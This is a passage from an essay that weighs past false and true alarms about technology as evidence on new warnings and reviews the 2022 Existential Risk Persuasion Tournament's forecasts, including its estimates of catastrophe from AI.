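A longer list is better evidence only if the compiler did not choose the cases by how they turned out. A list of technologies that people feared and then kept includes fire, writing, printing, trains and computers, but it leaves out hydrogen airships, which people rightly thought dangerous and stopped using for passengers. LeCun gave two more examples of abandoned technologies in his interview with The Hub. In the 1950s engineers seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and the American government funded Project Orion, a plan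 for a nuclear-powered rocket. He says both came to nothing because they were too dangerous. These examples support his view that people abandon technologies they can't make safe, but a list of needless fears would leave them out too.

Most of the technologies that people have feared may have been safe, but showing this would take a count of all of them, including those that people abandoned, banned or made safer. A collection like the Pessimists Archive is better evidence that newspapers often print alarming stories about harmless things.

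It is also doubtful that people have always feared technological doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no popular movement based on this fear during the Industrial Revolution. A few nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public paid little attention. Widespread fear that technology would end civilisation began only after the First World War. The essay attributes this partly to a loss of faith in progress, but weapons such as machine guns and artillery had also made war much more destructive. The timing suggests that the fear was at least partly a response to a real change in what technology could do.

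Some predictions made between the wars are also difficult to score. People expected bombers to destroy cities, and bombers did destroy much of London, Dresden and Tokyo. Many also expected the bombing to end civilisation, but they underestimated how much damage a civilisation could survive. Palladium notes that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki passed their pre-war populations within about a decade.

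### Famine, computers and the ozone layer

Counting failures is harder still when people act on a warning, because a false alarm and a prevented disaster can look the same afterwards. To tell them apart, we have to ask what would have happened if everyone had ignored the warning, and the answer differs greatly between cases.

The biologist Paul Ehrlich declared in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Famines struck several countries in that decade, including Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, but by most estimates they killed a few million people in total. The world's population has more than doubled since he wrote, and food is more plentiful.

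Ehrlich can't say his warning prevented the famine, because he had said it was too late to prevent it. Plant breeders in Mexico had been working since the 1940s on the high-yielding wheat that did most to prove him wrong. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Earlier, less fatalistic warnings may deserve some credit, because fear of hunger was one reason American foundations had paid for the research.

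The Y2K bug is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. Predictions ranged from wrong bank balances to nuclear missiles launching. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for this to a salesman of elephant repellent who cites the absence of elephants as proof that it works. He adds that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either.

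That comparison is the right kind of evidence, because the countries that prepared little act as a control group, but it isn't a clean experiment. Those countries often relied less on computers, and they received corrected software from the same international suppliers as everyone else. The bug could also do harm where repairers missed it. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Without the repairs there would probably have been many more failures like this, but there is little reason to think that missiles would have launched or that civilisation would have collapsed.

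The evidence is much better for the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the gases, and they later agreed to end it almost entirely. The layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production had kept growing, and found that two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

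Scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer before governments acted and the improvement afterwards, so nobody has to take the word of the people who gave the warning. Acting on it clearly averted a disaster, though it may not have averted a collapse. Losing most of the ozone layer would have caused a great deal of skin cancer and harmed crops, but nobody knows whether that would have brought down the world economy.

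People on both sides count such cases as support for their own view. Palladium includes pollution in its list of other people's failed prophecies, but then explains that most wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s and that manufacturers replaced the gases that destroy ozone. Those warnings might have come true if nobody had heeded them. The essay also counts *The Limits to Growth* (1972) as a failure, although the book's best-known scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century. The book's forecasts of scarce metals look poor so far, but it is too early to judge the collapse scenario a failure.

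In *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo makes the opposite error. He considers only predictions of doom that many relevant experts supported, and lists four. He counts overpopulation as false, ozone loss and nuclear war as real dangers that cooperation averted, and climate change as probably real. He concludes that warnings with expert support have usually described real threats to human existence. It is sensible to consider such warnings separately, since most of the failed predictions were religious prophecies. But he admits listing the four from memory, and he leaves out Y2K, which many computer scientists took seriously. Also, none of the four clearly threatened human existence, as opposed to threatening mass death or collapse.

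### How much an alarm is worth

Suppose, then, that most alarms really are false. A calculation can show how far that discredits the next one.

Suppose 10,000 new technologies and trends might be dangerous, and 100 of them (1%) are. People raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones. That makes 90 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so about 96% of all alarms are false.

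The alarms are still useful, even though nearly all of them are wrong. Each candidate starts with a 1% chance of being dangerous. That chance rises to 90 in 2,070, or a little over 4%, if someone raises an alarm, and falls to 10 in 7,930, or about 0.13%, if nobody does. A candidate that people warn about is therefore more than 30 times as likely to be dangerous as one that nobody mentions.

The value of an alarm depends on how much more likely people are to raise one about a real danger than about something harmless. The table varies only the rate of alarms about harmless things.

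| Share of harmless candidates that cause alarm | Share of alarms that are false | Chance that a new alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | 31% |
| 20% | 96% | 4% |
| 90% | 99% | 1% |

In the bottom row, people raise the alarm about nearly everything, so an alarm leaves the chance at 1%, where it started. This would be our situation if Pinker's account of prophets were the whole story. But the share of false alarms is almost the same in the bottom two rows, so someone who had only a list of failed predictions could hardly tell the two apart. They would also need to count the harmless things that nobody feared. There must be many of these, but nobody keeps a record of them.

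A 4% chance can justify some responses and not others. If a precaution would remove the danger completely, it is worth taking on average as long as it costs less than about one twenty-third of the harm. That standard justifies paying for a careful investigation of almost any plausible threat to civilisation, but not starting a war over one, so Pinker's example of Iraq is a better argument against drastic action than against listening to warnings.

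An investigation can also change the odds that an alarm is real. Suppose a technical review supports 80% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. An alarm that passes it then has a 27% chance of being real. This works only if the reviewers' errors are independent of those made by the people who raised the alarm. If both groups come from the same circle, read the same books and win attention in the same way, their agreement adds much less. Once the public evidence is good enough, the record of the person who gave the warning hardly matters. Anyone could check Molina and Rowland's chemistry, regardless of how many earlier warnings by other people had been wrong.

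### The 2022 tournament

Most modern warnings give a probability, so we can't simply mark them true or false. We can instead check whether people who give catastrophe a low probability are better forecasters than people who give it a high one. The largest attempt to test this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on questions about the next year or two, and 89 experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for giving reasons that persuaded others. In this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The Forecasting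 Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimates.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave it a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it about 3%. Few participants changed their minds over months of discussion.

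Superforecasters gave a 9% chance to a disaster that would kill more than 800 million people. This is much lower than the estimates of many people who warn of catastrophe, and some optimists take such lower figures as support for trusting the past, because superforecasters often start from base rates. But a 9% chance of a disaster on that scale is still much too high to dismiss.

The sample of experts is also a problem. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry about these risks. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. People who gave a high estimate for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. They may have had a sound general reason, such as doubts about how well governments handle emergencies, or they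 may simply have been more pessimistic.

Very small probabilities are also hard to express. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction that were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when they answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but nobody had tested that.

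### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
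|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21% | 9% |
| AI score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 9% | 2% |

On average, experts gave the four outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. These underestimates are closer to one mistake than to four, because language models improved faster than people expected and that affected every row. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, experts more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that machines took 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected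 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts were readier to expect rapid change, which made their forecasts more accurate than superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

The typical participant did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that continues the current trend. This result favours people who trust the past. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Over three years, predicting no change would also have been right on most days for Russell's chicken, which the farmer fed daily until he killed it.

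The correlations between the participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk were also all close to zero. That could mean that neither optimists nor pessimists are better forecasters, or that questions about the next three years test a different skill. Even if humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about who was right, favouring the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction over the experts' 6% by just 1.05 to one.

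The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to score another set of questions in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work) exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### From errors about AI to estimates of catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI have also underestimated the danger from it. That doesn't follow automatically, because a forecast of catastrophe from AI combines at least two judgements:

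chance of catastrophe = chance that powerful AI arrives × chance that it then causes catastrophe.

AI systems' test scores are evidence mainly about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Someone who thinks that it would be easy to control can accept that it is coming sooner than expected and still consider catastrophe very unlikely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 follow-up project that shows how much this matters. The project brought together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. At the end, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave it 20%. But the two groups almost agreed about the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important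 mental work by 2100, which the sceptics put at 90% and the worried group at 88%.

If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what that AI would do and how well people could control it, and a forecaster's mistakes about mathematics tests are weak evidence on either point.

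The speed of progress matters more for *when* a disaster might happen. The same sceptics gave a 30% chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, not far below the worried group's 40%. So they did not regard the danger as a false alarm, but they placed nearly all of it after 2100. If they did so because they expected AI to develop slowly, its recent progress is a reason to move some of that risk into this century. Faster progress also leaves people less time to learn how to control AI before they depend on it. But if the sceptics expected the delay because institutions change slowly, or because people would stop using systems that misbehaved, then faster progress on tests gives them much less reason to revise their estimate.
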